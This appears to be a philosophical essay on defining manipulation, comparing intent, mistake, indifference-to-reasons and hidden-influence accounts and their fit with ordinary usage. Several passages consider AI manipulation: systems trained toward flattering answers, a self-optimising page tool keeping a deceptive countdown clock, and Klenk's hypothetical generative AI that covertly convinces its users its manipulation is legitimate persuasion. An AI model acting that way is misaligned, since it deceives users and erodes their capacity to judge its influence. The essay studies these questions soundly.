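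Micha Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle's definition gets things backwards. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks she ought to fear his own group's power. The principal may also want to stop her from thinking clearly. But if he believes unthinking submission is the ideal state for her, Noggle's definition doesn't count him as a manipulator, because he isn't leading her away from what he considers ideal.

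Werner's most extreme character is Egon, who values only the satisfaction of his own desires. Egon thinks other people's beliefs and emotions are ideal when they serve his interests. He deceives people and plays on their emotions whenever it helps him, yet by his own standards he never leads anyone astray. So the more self-centred someone's idea of what is good for others, the harder it is for him to count as a manipulator. We would expect the opposite, since self-centred people with little empathy seem especially likely to manipulate.

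Werner says that Egon is only an extreme case of a common bias. This seems right, and it means Egon can tell us something about normal people even if he is very disturbed. A father who wants his son to take over the family business can easily convince himself that it would be best for the son. If he then plays on the son's guilt, his sincerity may make him less blameworthy, but he still seems to be manipulating his son.

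Werner also describes false positives, which he considers the best evidence against the definition. Egon sometimes tells someone an inconvenient truth in a flash of empathy. The principal, out of professional habit, once helps the student more than he thinks is good for her. Both believe they are moving the other person away from the ideal state, so the definition seems to count their honesty and kindness as manipulation. But these cases are weaker than the earlier ones, because a defender of Noggle can say that the principal intends only to answer the student's question. He may foresee that this will educate her, which he considers bad, but it doesn't follow that he intends to lead her astray.

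Noggle's definition is also hard to apply. He conceded in 1996 that others would struggle to tell whether someone was acting manipulatively, and hoped that we would examine our own intentions. Werner replies that the definition leaves unclear what we should look for. For example, a devout woman might ask an atheist friend whether to leave her religious community. If the atheist considers what would be ideal for herself in that situation, she ignores her friend's faith. If she considers what would be ideal given everything her friend believes, she is no longer using her own standards.

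Noggle later suggested using the influencer's standards to decide whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and objective standards to decide public policy, such as whether doctors may use nudges. Werner objects that nothing would then connect the ethical and the political uses of the word. A doctor could be innocent of manipulating her patients while following a policy that we reject as manipulative. The two judgments are consistent, but we would need to say which sense we mean.

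### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that what matters is something manipulators fail to do, rather than the special intention that philosophers have tried to identify.

To apply Klenk's indifference account, we first check whether an influence has a goal, such as getting someone to do, think or feel something. This excludes the tall man. We then ask why the influencer chose this means. The influence is manipulation unless the aim of revealing reasons to the target explains the choice.

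Klenk states the second condition slightly differently in *(Online) Manipulation*, where the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the target may have. Roughly, the manipulator thinks, "I want you to do this, and I would have chosen this method even if it didn't show you your reasons for doing it." The second half of this thought need not be conscious.

Suppose a scammer texts a parent, pretending to be their child in trouble, and asks for money. On Noggle's 1996 definition, this is manipulation because the scammer wants the parent to believe something he knows is false. Klenk's account also classifies it as manipulation, but because the scammer would use whatever gets him the money, and a false belief happens to work.

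The two accounts disagree about a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He thinks the food is good for them and doesn't want anyone to make a mistake, so it is hard to see how he intends to lead them astray. Klenk still counts him as a manipulator because he chose the placement for its effect on what pupils eat. He may care a lot about their reasons for eating healthily, but he didn't choose this method to show them those reasons.

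Klenk's account handles Egon well, since he chooses his methods only by how well they serve him. It also covers Joan if we accept that she is after something, because a lavish present doesn't show anyone why they should visit more often. It also explains how the man with the bad heart could manipulate his sister without realizing it.

The racist principal is a harder case. If he uses a certain tone because it stops the student from thinking, he manipulates her. But if he sincerely tries to show her what he takes to be a good reason for fear, he is aiming to reveal reasons, even though there are none. Klenk has to decide whether it is enough that the influencer takes something to be a reason. If it is, Werner's objection to Noggle also applies to Klenk. If it isn't, we need an independent view of what reasons people have, which Noggle hoped to avoid.

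The same question arises for Mike, who makes Janice feel guilty about her trip to New York. Klenk says the indifference account correctly counts Mike as a manipulator. But Mike thinks her guilt is appropriate, and he may tell her that her parents will be "sick with fear" because he considers their fear a good reason for her to stay at home. If so, the aim of revealing a reason explains why he says it, at least the first time, but explains less well why he repeats it all weekend.

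### Does the account count too much?

Klenk also discusses a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment. She doesn't care about the environment and uses the arguments only because they will get her elected. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters. Many people would call her a hypocrite instead, since the voters heard sound arguments and responded to them sensibly.

Innocent everyday influence is a bigger problem. A father sings to his baby because singing makes her fall asleep, not because it shows her a reason to sleep. A job candidate chooses an interview suit for the impression it makes, so wearing it seems to count as manipulation too, although Klenk himself doesn't regard it that way. A defender could say that the suit gives the interviewer a reason, because it shows that the candidate takes the job seriously. This may be true of some candidates, but others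 wear a suit only because they have heard that it works.

Klenk accepts some of these consequences. According to *(Online) Manipulation*, parents manipulate young children when they get them to do things without appealing to reasons, though Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. The account isn't meant to make manipulation sound bad. It also allows some coercion to count as manipulation that has the additional feature of force or a loss of agency.

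This position is consistent, but it differs from ordinary usage, in which people usually contrast manipulation with coercion and seem to hear "manipulative" as a criticism. Dekker's survey gives the account only limited support, because a link between perceived indifference and perceived manipulation doesn't show that indifference is enough for manipulation.

### Indifference without a mind

A machine can't be careless in the way that Egon is, but Klenk thinks we can also apply the account by asking what a means of influence is *for*. Animals, automated systems and even simple tools can have goals in this sense. For example, when a video ends, a prompt may suggest that you watch another. If the prompt's function is to keep you watching, and not to show you why the next video is worth your time, it is manipulative on this reading, whatever anybody at the company intended.

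Klenk raises the worry that every generative AI system might then be manipulative. He compares such systems to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speakers who are indifferent to truth. If a system produces words because they are likely to come next, it doesn't produce them to reveal reasons. But a definition that counted all these systems as manipulative wouldn't help anyone separate their legitimate uses from the rest.

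The first step of the account partly answers the question. Predicting the next word is not, by itself, an attempt to get a reader to do, think or feel anything, so a system that only did this wouldn't manipulate anyone. But developers also adjust these systems using people's ratings of their answers. This gives the system something like a goal that involves people, which is to produce answers they rate highly.

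Whether such a system is manipulative should then depend on which answers get high ratings. Revealing reasons is part of what the training selects for if raters prefer clear explanations, but not if they prefer flattery. The account therefore needn't imply that every such system is manipulative, but applying it may require knowing a lot about how developers trained the model.

Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A large difference would be a sign of indifference. But the comparison requires first deciding what reasons the user has, and people will disagree about that except on impersonal questions, such as when a train leaves.

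### A tool that keeps whatever sells

Web companies often show different versions of a page to different visitors to see which does best, which is called A/B testing. Klenk borrows an example from the designer Harry Brignull, in which a tool runs the test and automatically installs the winning version. Suppose a shop owner switches on such a tool, and the winning version has a clock that counts down to the end of an offer but restarts for every visitor. Customers hurry to buy, and the owner, who only wanted more sales, never looks at the page.

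If a designer had drawn up that version in order to mislead people, the designer would be an ordinary manipulator working at a distance. Suppose instead that software also generated the versions. Then nobody intended to mislead the customers, and on Noggle's 1996 definition nobody manipulated them. Baron's view might still count the owner as a manipulator, since she aimed at sales and may have known that these tools can select misleading designs. If she never considered that possibility, "reckless" seems too strong, and she was at most negligent.

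The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several answers we could give about the tool itself. Two come from philosophers who hold that manipulation in the strict sense requires intent. Pepp and colleagues think technology can manipulate in a looser sense, while Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. In the table, an answer *revises* the ordinary concept if it changes what we say about people, and *extends* it if it only adds machines.

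| Answer | Does the tool manipulate? | Effect on the folk concept |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the intent requirement | Yes | Revises it, since unintended human influence could count |
| Keep the requirement and apply it strictly | No | None, if ordinary speakers require intent |
| Allow a looser sense (Pepp and colleagues) | Yes, in that sense | Extends it |
| Speak of manipulation-like influence (Nyholm) | No, but it does something similar | None, but adds a second concept |
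| Ask whether the means serves to reveal reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Extends it to machines and revises it for people |
| Trace the fault to a careless designer | Yes, if the designer took too little care | Extends it, but revises it if carelessness isn't enough in human cases |

Dropping intent is the least attractive answer, because the tall man would again count as a manipulator unless we added another condition to exclude him. Denying that the tool manipulates anyone is easier to defend, since the word is an accusation and it makes little sense to accuse software. But if the owner had chosen the same clock on purpose, we would readily call it manipulative, even though the customers would have seen the same page.

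The looser sense fits both points. We call a diet healthy because it makes people healthy, although the diet itself can't be in good health. In the same way, we could call a page manipulative because it affects customers as a manipulator would. Nyholm's phrase conveys much the same idea with less risk of suggesting that the software has a mind. The choice between the two terms would matter if a rule prohibited "manipulation" but didn't cover influence that merely resembles it.

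Tracing the fault to the designer works well if somebody could easily have checked the page. It works less well as systems become more autonomous and do things their designers neither intended nor foresaw. Suppose two shops end up with the same misleading clock, one through carelessness and the other despite a thorough review that missed it. On this answer, only the first shop's page is manipulative. That distinction makes sense for assigning blame, but it is odd to classify the pages differently when their clocks are the same.

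AI researchers have also tried defining intent so that a machine can have it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The paper does not claim that such systems have minds, and it states that designers remain responsible for making them safe. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses this idea to separate systematic manipulation from effects that arise by chance.

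*Strengthening the EU AI Act* also cites four conditions for saying that a system aims at an outcome. The system must have other actions available, be able to recognize the outcome, predict that its action will lead to it, and gain some advantage from it. The page-testing tool meets the first two, since it has other pages to choose from and can count sales. Its estimate that the clock will sell more could count as a prediction. It is much less clear that the tool gains any advantage, unless a higher score counts as one.

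But even a tool that met all four conditions would only be aiming at sales. It would meet them just as well if the winning page had the clearest description of the product. So this kind of intent shows that an influence isn't accidental, but we need something else, such as trickery or indifference to reasons, to show that it is manipulation.

### Victims without a manipulator

All of these answers concern whoever or whatever does the influencing, but Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts from the target. If Iago turned out to be a robot, whatever is wrong with the way Othello became jealous would still be wrong. Even if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could complain about how he came to believe it. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can play this part without having intentions.

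This account fits the customers' case, since they can reasonably say that a false deadline wronged them, whoever was responsible for it. But injustice also explains much behaviour that involves no manipulation. If your employer illegally underpays you and you take an evening job, the injustice explains why you work evenings, yet nobody would say you had been manipulated into it. Klenk requires the injustice to explain the behaviour "in the relevant sense", so the account depends heavily on what that phrase means.

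It also separates manipulating from being manipulated. Klenk's account of manipulating is morally neutral, while his account of being manipulated requires an injustice. A father who sings his baby to sleep could therefore manipulate her without her being manipulated, unless the lullaby wrongs her in some way. Most people would find it contradictory to say that he manipulated her but she wasn't manipulated.

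### What would ordinary speakers say?

We have very little evidence about whether ordinary speakers think manipulation requires intent. The experiments on blame didn't ask participants what counts as manipulation, and the researchers applied the word themselves in the study of AI companions. People say that apps manipulate them, but they also speak figuratively of machines as having feelings, so we can't tell from such remarks how literally they mean "manipulate".

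Using Willemsen and Reuter's method, researchers could ask participants to rate how contradictory it sounds to say "My sister manipulated me, but she wasn't trying to get me to do anything", and then "The website manipulated me, but nobody was trying to get me to do anything". If only the first sounded contradictory, that would suggest that people already use "manipulate" more loosely for machines. If both did, calling the page-testing tool a manipulator would change the folk concept. A third sentence, "My sister manipulated me, but she didn't realize it", would test whether people agree with Manne about Joan.

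## When does accuracy justify departing from ordinary usage?

Judged by ordinary verdicts, every definition discussed so far gets some case wrong. Its defender can change the definition or, as Noggle allows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reject the verdict. Whether rejecting the verdict is justified depends on what the definition is for.

### Describing a concept or replacing it

Conceptual analysis tries to state what people already mean by a word. Balaguer (2015), in *Conceptual analysis and x-phi*, argues that only facts about ordinary speakers can make such an analysis correct, above all their linguistic intentions (what they have in mind when they use the word). He imagines a theory on which people have free will if and only if they can dunk a basketball. The theory is hopeless only because nobody means this by "free will", not because anything is wrong with the concept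 of being able to dunk.

His argument carries over to manipulation. Hidden influence, influence that induces mistakes and influence that is indifferent to reasons all exist, and philosophers have said what each of them is. We still need to find out which of them, if any, people mean by "manipulation". This is a problem for Klenk's narrow criterion, on which a definition should capture all and only cases of manipulation, because we have no independent list of cases to check a theory against, as Balaguer points out about free choices. Someone who says that nagging isn't really manipulation, even if people call it that, needs to explain how they know.

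Many philosophers think that the correct definition of a concept depends partly on usage and partly on other things, such as whether the concept is coherent or useful. Balaguer replies with an example. Suppose juries convict more guilty people and fewer innocent ones when the judge gives them one definition of "reasonable doubt" instead of another. That is an excellent reason to use the definition in court, but it doesn't show that this is what a reasonable doubt is. He also argues that a correct analysis can describe something impossible. Otherwise, it would make no sense for philosophers to argue, as some do, that free will as we ordinarily conceive it is impossible. Balaguer seems right about what words mean, though we may still have good reasons to stop using a concept.

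The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing one concept with another "explication". His example was "fish", which in everyday use originally included whales. Biologists needed a class of animals about which they could make many general statements, so they replaced the everyday concept with a narrower one that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water. This excludes whales, but a fishmonger can still use the everyday concept.

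Carnap set four requirements for a good replacement:

- **Similarity:** it can do the old concept's work in the contexts that matter, though it may classify some cases differently.
- **Exactness:** it has clearer rules of use than the old concept.
- **Fruitfulness:** it lets us state many general truths.
- **Simplicity:** its definition, and the general truths that use it, are simple. Carnap thought this the least important.

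Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, loosens two of Carnap's four requirements for a replacement concept. He argues that a replacement need only be no vaguer than the original, because *piscis* would be an improvement on "fish" even if its borders were just as blurred. He also thinks that a replacement's ability to explain and predict should count, along with the number of general truths it supports. All four requirements are matters of degree, and how much each demands depends on the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, concludes that no concept has a single "correct" replacement.

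### Hidden influence as a replacement

If we treat the hidden influence account as a proposal to replace the ordinary concept of manipulation, it matters less that it leaves out Mike's guilt trip and the subscription that is tiring to cancel. Carnap's biologists likewise left out whales when they replaced the ordinary concept of fish. The account still covers Iago, the swindler and the salesman who poses as a neutral adviser, so it is fairly similar to the concept it would replace. But it also covers influences that nobody complains about. Klenk notes that hidden mental processes lie behind many of our decisions, and that these often seem perfectly legitimate.

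The account could be quite exact once its defenders settle what has to stay hidden: the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the message. The supermarket shopper who doesn't know what the slow music is for is a victim of hidden influence if the mechanism has to be hidden, but not if the intended result does. The phrase "could not easily become aware" is also vague, since a psychologist might notice in seconds what most shoppers never would. The definition is simple enough to fit into one sentence, and Klenk grants that it seems easy to apply.

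Fruitfulness is the hardest test. Biologists benefited from no longer classing whales as fish, because much that is true of cod and herring is false of whales. To show a similar benefit, a defender of the hidden influence account needs generalisations that hold for hidden influence but not for open guilt trips. One candidate is that hidden influence stops working when people notice it. If noticing made a large difference, that would be a good reason to put guilt trips in a separate class. The survey on manipulative website designs and the case of the doctors charmed by drug companies' representatives both suggest that noticing doesn't make a large difference. But the survey relied on what people said about themselves, so a proper experiment could still support the generalisation.

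Recent work on AI uses the idea of hiddenness without defining manipulation by it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* treats hiddenness as a matter of degree and lists it alongside exploiting vulnerabilities and targeting individuals. On its account, an influence can count as manipulation without having every feature on the list. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* associates the most dangerous manipulation with targets who don't fully realise how someone is shaping their judgement. Both uses are compatible with counting open guilt trips as manipulation.

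Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, distinguishes full explication, which retires the old concept from a field of study, from partial explication, which introduces a new concept and keeps the old one. Astronomers had a reason to fully explicate "planet" because they had discovered Eris, an object more massive than Pluto, and couldn't use the everyday concept to determine whether it was a tenth planet. Researchers have no comparable reason to stop calling guilt trips manipulation. They can study "covert manipulation" under that name and still get any benefits of the narrower concept.

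### Does a replacement change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept does not help someone who is puzzled by the concept itself. He wrote that to do this is "to change the subject", not to solve the problem, and compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The plate can't be both, and neither Jessica nor Luke seems to be wrong, so it seems to be neither, which is hard to believe. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show which of them is mistaken. But we still don't know what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth, or why it seemed convincing.

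Manipulation raises a similar puzzle. Mike's guilt trip looks like manipulation, but because Janice can see what he is doing, it is hard to say how it differs from both persuasion and coercion. If we define manipulation as hidden influence, Mike no longer manipulates her, and the puzzle disappears without our learning how open influence can be manipulative.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but crude. A bacteriologist who needs a very thin slice uses a microtome, which is made for the job, and nobody accuses him of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher rightly objected that the bacteriologist's problem isn't about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's problem is about ordinary language. Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and should disappear.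 He is probably right about some of them, but we would have to show this for each problem, and no obvious ambiguity produces the one about Mike.

Maher has a better defence of explication, which is that we can prove something about the precise concept and then see whether the same reasoning works for the ordinary one. For example, someone might argue that hidden influence is bad because it gives people no chance to object, and then ask whether guilt trips also make it harder to object. Pinder accepts this method but points out that it works only if we keep the ordinary concept, since otherwise we would have nothing to compare the precise one with.

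Pinder adds that even fully replacing a concept can solve the original problem, provided the same puzzle arises for the new concept and we can see how to solve it there. Noggle's mistake account might do this for Mike and Janice. It still counts many open guilt trips as manipulation, and it addresses the puzzle of how Janice can see exactly what her father is doing and still go wrong. Its explanation, which may be false, is that she acts against her better judgement.

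How far a definition can depart from ordinary usage without changing the subject depends on its purpose. Brun notes that biologists' definitions of "berry" exclude strawberries and include bananas, which would be useless to a cook but does botanists no harm. He concedes that Strawson's objection about changing the subject has a point when we are studying the ordinary concept itself. Philosophers still haven't settled the matter. Sundell (2020) argues in *Changing the Subject* that Herman Cappelen's well-known reply defeats one version of the objection but not another. *The Old Problem Problem*, a paper on conceptual engineering, maintains that nobody has yet dealt with the objection in a fully satisfactory way.

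A researcher who wants to know how often chatbots influence people without their noticing can therefore define "manipulation" as hidden influence, and Strawson would not object. She changes the subject only if she then presents her result as showing how often chatbots do what people complain about when they say "you're manipulating me".

### Mistakes about cases and defects in the concept

People can misapply a sound concept. Someone who calls a man a bachelor because she hasn't heard about his wedding is wrong about the man, not about what bachelors are. A concept can also be defective itself, for example by being self-contradictory. Theorists who want to depart from ordinary usage for the sake of accuracy often have evidence that people misapply a concept, but that is no reason to change what the word means.

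False beliefs about psychology are a good example. Many of the people in Osman's first survey who mentioned advertising brought up subliminal messages. Suppose a woman complains that a cinema manipulated her into buying a Coke by flashing a message too briefly for her to see, but such messages can't have this effect. We can test what kind of mistake she has made by telling her so. If she withdraws the complaint, she was wrong only about the facts. If she insists that the cinema manipulated her just by trying, then her concept of manipulation covers failed attempts.

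People may also misjudge how easily others can influence them. If nearly everyone thinks that advertising works less well on them than on others, as some of the consumers studied by Khon and colleagues seemed to, many of them must be wrong. This too is a mistake about the facts, but it can distort a definition based on what people report from their own lives. People may not notice the most skilful manipulation, so clumsy attempts will make up too large a share of their reports. Invented stories avoid this problem because the researcher can tell participants what is happening in the story.

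Inconsistency looks like better evidence against ordinary judgements. Suppose a man says that his sister manipulates their mother by sighing about her rent, but that he doesn't when he sighs about his own. If he can't point to a difference, at least one of his judgements is wrong, although the inconsistency doesn't show which.

However, judgments can seem inconsistent when they aren't. Participants in the study by Niker and colleagues found a trusted friend less manipulative than an acquaintance who did the same thing. They may think, reasonably, that manipulation depends partly on the relationship. A philosopher who thinks that only the method of influence matters will call the difference a bias, but he can't assume his own theory to prove them wrong. It would be fairer to show participants both stories side by side and ask whether they stand by both answers.

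Sometimes the inconsistency may be in the concept itself. Barnhill thinks this is so when we ask whose standards decide whether Janice's guilt is excessive. If Barnhill is right, a theorist who wants a definite answer has to depart from usage. Balaguer would allow this as a revision of the concept but not as a discovery about it. He thinks that if our intentions fit two concepts equally well, the word is indeterminate between them, and that it is "a kind of cheating" to pick the neater one and say we meant it all along.

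Judgements can also change with the wording of a question. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe a well-known example from research on free will. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to hold someone in a deterministic world responsible if they read a concrete story about him, but tend to say the opposite if the question is abstract. Similarly, people might agree that manipulation is always secret and then call Mike's open guilt trip manipulation. Balaguer gives us a reason to trust the second answer more, because people can know how to use a word without being able to define it. Still, a vivid story can make readers angry with a character and quicker to accuse him, so the concrete answer isn't automatically right.

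If people in two countries disagreed about whether guilt trips are manipulative even when they agreed about all the facts, Balaguer would say that they have different concepts and that neither group is mistaken. There would then be no single folk concept for a definition to match, and any definition meant for both countries would depart from ordinary usage in at least one of them. The surveys by Osman and Bechlivanidis found broad agreement across many countries, but only about manipulation outside awareness.

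The word "manipulation" doesn't seem to work like "water". On the view that Balaguer accepts, we use "water" for whatever the stuff in our lakes and rivers really is, so chemists could show that we had all been wrong to call some clear liquid water. If "manipulation" worked the same way, psychologists might discover that guilt trips don't belong with lies because they work by a different mechanism. But most people would probably go on calling guilt trips manipulation, since they already know that a guilt trip doesn't work like a lie.

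### The persuaded users

Klenk's thought experiment seems to show that people could collectively be wrong about what manipulation is. In it, a generative AI system changes its users' views so that they consider it legitimate persuasion when the system bypasses their reason, influences them covertly and tries to induce mistakes in them. Klenk says that designers and regulators should not respond by entirely revising their theory of manipulation, and concludes that what counts as manipulation doesn't depend wholly on what people think.

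Most of us would agree about the designers, but there are two ways to understand what has happened to the users. They may still mean what we mean by "manipulation" but misapply the concept because the system has misled them about its own behaviour. We can say this without departing from ordinary usage. Alternatively, the system may have changed what they mean by the word. What they say may then be true in their new sense, but it has no bearing on whether the system manipulated them in our sense.

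On either reading, someone who agrees with Balaguer can accept Klenk's verdict about the designers. The example shows that covert influence wouldn't become innocent just because a future survey recorded a change of opinion. It also gives us a reason to be less confident about today's verdicts, since advertisers, politicians and employers have had many chances to influence what we regard as normal persuasion. If some of us no longer call certain sales tactics manipulative, we may have thought about them or just got used to them.

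The example depends on an ordinary judgement, so it doesn't show that theorists may ignore such judgements. It works only if readers, who haven't encountered the system themselves, already judge that it manipulates its users. A reader without that intuition would have no reason to think the users are mistaken.

The mistake can't simply be that the users changed their minds, either. Klenk himself argues that some influences that bypass conscious deliberation, such as ordinary testimony, aren't manipulation. If a system convinced its users of this with good arguments, they would judge that some ways of bypassing deliberation are legitimate, as Klenk's persuaded users do, but we would say that they had learned something. The difference is in how each system changed its users' views. Saying that one persuaded its users and the other manipulated them would use the concept in dispute. We can partly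 avoid this circle by asking simpler questions, such as whether the system told its users anything false, and whether they would keep their new opinion if they found out how they had acquired it.

### Whose judgements count as evidence?

If ordinary judgements can be unreliable, relying on philosophers' judgements instead may not help, even though philosophers have thought about the cases for longer. Jongepier and Klenk warn that philosophers are a small and unusual group, and their training may distort their judgements too. Balaguer thinks that people who accept a theory about a word can expect their intuitions to come to agree with it, perhaps because they have begun to use the word differently. A defender of the hidden influence account may therefore be sincere when he says that Mike's guilt trip doesn't seem like manipulation to him, but his judgement may reflect his theory rather than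 the ordinary concept.

Untrained participants, by contrast, often don't understand what a thought experiment is asking of them, in Balaguer's experience, and try to guess the objectively correct answer instead of saying how they would use the word. Researchers can explain the task better, but the more they train people, the more they risk changing participants' intuitions. Balaguer sees no easy solution, though he thinks both groups provide legitimate evidence.

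Jongepier and Klenk also raise the possibility that manipulation is a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. If so, we would learn less about it from surveys of laypeople. This may be true of a concept that philosophers have constructed, but it is hard to believe of the concept people use in everyday complaints about their relatives.

We also shouldn't assume that expertise helps. Sytsma and colleagues describe how Eric Schwitzgebel tested the old idea that studying ethics makes people more ethical. He checked the holdings of 32 academic libraries and found that obscure ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Stealing a library book is very different from misjudging whether a guilt trip is manipulative, but the claim that philosophers are better at recognising manipulation is also empirical. Researchers could test it by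 checking whether irrelevant changes in wording affect philosophers' verdicts less than other people's.

Even a theorist who intends to replace the folk concept needs to know what it is, because Carnap requires the new concept to be similar to the old one. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach has shown how to measure this similarity. As Pinder reports, Schupbach had people watch balls being drawn from one of two urns, which contained different numbers of black and white balls. After each draw, they rated how well each urn would explain the results so far. He then compared their ratings with several formulas for the strength of an explanation and found that one matched best. Researchers could do the same for manipulation by asking people which of fifty varied influences are manipulative and comparing the answers with what each definition implies. A defender of the hidden influence account would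 then know whether it excludes a few of the cases people call manipulation or most of them.

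## Can moral and practical reasons justify a different definition?

A definition can fit ordinary usage well and still do harm once people act on it. For example, courts might be unable to apply it, or it might lead officials to blame victims. Philosophers who do conceptual engineering think such effects can be good reasons to adopt a different definition.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger made this way of thinking well known. In an article published in 2000, she asked what gender and race are, and what we want them to be. To answer, we have to decide what legitimate purposes we have for these concepts and find definitions that serve them. Haslanger wanted concepts that would help to fight injustice, so she defined women, roughly, as people whom a society subordinates because it takes them to have female bodies. This definition excludes anyone whom nobody subordinates, even if most people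 would call her a woman. Haslanger accepted this because she wasn't trying to describe common usage.

Designers who want to build a value into a product also have to choose between rival conceptions of that value. Klenk credits Himmelreich and Köhler (2022) and Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) with drawing attention to this problem. For example, if "trustworthy AI" means reliable AI, engineers will test how often a system's answers are correct. If it means benevolent AI, they also have to ask whose interests the system serves. A shopping assistant that gives accurate information but recommends whatever earns the highest commission is reliable without being benevolent. Ordinary usage seems to allow both meanings, so the engineers need some other reason to choose. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven tentatively propose ways to weigh moral and practical reasons, but Klenk thinks it is still an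 open question when a conception is bad enough to count as defective.

### Mud on the pavement

In Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson ask Haslanger's question about manipulation. They consider a looser sense in which machines might be said to manipulate us, but they prefer a concept that applies to machines literally, whether or not machines have minds. One such concept defines manipulation only by its effect on the target, for instance as influence that disrupts her rational decision-making.

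That definition covers too much. In their example, Jane has avoided cracks in the pavement since she learned a rhyme about them as a child. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and tries not to step on it. The mud has given her a false belief and an unreasonable fear, but it hasn't manipulated her.

Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that something manipulates people only if it behaves as it does, or has the features it has, partly because this tends to influence people in the relevant way. The mud fails this condition because its resemblance to a crack has nothing to do with Jane's fear of cracks. But Facebook's advertising system chooses an advert because people are likely to click on it, and the page-testing tool keeps its restarting clock because the clock makes customers hurry, so both meet the condition.

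This condition might already be part of the ordinary concept, but Pepp and colleagues suspect that people have several closely related concepts of manipulation, so they also defend the condition on practical grounds. If we want the concept in order to prevent harmful influence, we should look for things that keep influencing people in the same way because it works. There is little point in looking for streaks of mud, which are very numerous and each affect hardly anyone.

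They also argue that leaving out intent has a practical advantage, because lawmakers could regulate a system without making fallible judgements about anyone's state of mind. This is a good argument about software, which may not have any intentions to discover, but a weaker one about people, since courts already have to judge intentions in fraud trials. The argument therefore supports a special rule for machines at least as well as it supports a new definition for everybody.

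### Who has to be on guard?

Klenk gives a moral reason against defining manipulation as hidden influence. On that definition, manipulation ends once someone exposes it. We might then try to fight manipulation by teaching potential victims to notice more, which shifts some of the burden from manipulators to the people they manipulate. Klenk thinks regulating what manipulators do would be more appropriate.

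The hidden influence account doesn't imply that victims should do anything. A pickpocket has to take your wallet without your noticing, but nobody concludes that the police should teach people to hold on to their wallets instead of arresting pickpockets. A legislator who adopts the account can still punish those who influence people secretly. Klenk's argument must therefore rest on an empirical claim about how people would probably respond to the definition. They may well respond as he fears, because warnings and lessons in spotting tricks are cheaper than enforcement. The survey of manipulative website designs suggests that such lessons wouldn't help much, since people who knew about the designs still couldn't resist them.

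The definition could also help some victims, because it is unfair to blame someone for falling for an influence she could not easily have noticed. But it treats people who do notice the influence much worse. Suppose a customer sees exactly how a company is wearing her down and then gives up on cancelling her subscription. A court that used this definition would have to rule that the company had not manipulated her. This seems a stronger moral objection than the one about watchfulness, although it matters less if some other rule protects her.

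### What courts, designers and social scientists need

Practical reasons depend on who will use the definition. A judge needs one that she can apply to the available evidence and that companies could have followed before the case came to court. False positives are serious for her because she would be punishing someone innocent. A designer who checks a health assistant before its release can accept more of them, since she usually only has to rewrite a harmless message. A social scientist who counts manipulative messages can tolerate some false positives and false negatives, but needs different research assistants to classify the same message in the same way.

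A definition that suits one of these people may be useless to another. On the mistake account, we can't tell whether a child who nags her parents is manipulating them until we know whether they gave in against their better judgement. A psychologist can find this out by interviewing the parents, but a designer has no customers to interview yet. She could more easily apply Klenk's indifference account, because she knows why she chose a particular message. A judge applying that account would have to reconstruct the designer's reasons from emails and testimony.

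Klenk thinks that influence that bypasses rationality is harder to identify in practice than hidden influence. But being easy to apply is an advantage only if a definition already picks out roughly the right cases. A law that defined manipulation as writing in red capital letters, for example, would be very easy to enforce but would pick out the wrong cases.

A definition may also affect how many remedies we need. If it lists both hidden influence and open pressure, a company that promises to "design for non-manipulation" has to say which kind it means, because a disclaimer does nothing about pressure. Klenk therefore sees a practical advantage in finding a factor common to all manipulation, which would make a single ethical and regulatory response easier.

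This is a reason to look for a common factor, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Doctors' work would be easier if all poisons had the same antidote, but acting as if they did would kill patients. If guilt trips and hidden fees need different remedies, changing the definition won't change that. A definition that made them look alike could do harm by encouraging a regulator to use one remedy for both.

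### Can a useful label be the wrong label?

Pepp and colleagues suggest that, even if machines can't literally manipulate anyone, calling them manipulative might lead us to examine the harm they do, criticise their developers and consider how to regulate them. They also warn that such talk may confuse us. Imagining an algorithm as a person with goals may help us predict what it will do, but a tobacco company may be too unlike a single mind for the same exercise to work.

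The good effects of calling software manipulative seem to be the wrong kind of reason for thinking that it is. If someone offered you a thousand pounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you would have a reason to want the belief, but no evidence for it. Similarly, if a shop would remove its restarting clock because we called the clock manipulative, we have a reason to call it manipulative, but that doesn't show that it is.

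A conceptual engineer can reply that she is proposing a definition, not offering evidence for a belief, and the effects of adopting a proposal are relevant to whether we should adopt it. This is a good reply as long as she keeps her reasons for the definition separate from the claims she makes with it. She may choose a definition because it would help regulators, but after that only facts about the clock can show that it is manipulative. She can't keep widening the definition whenever she finds another design she would like banned.

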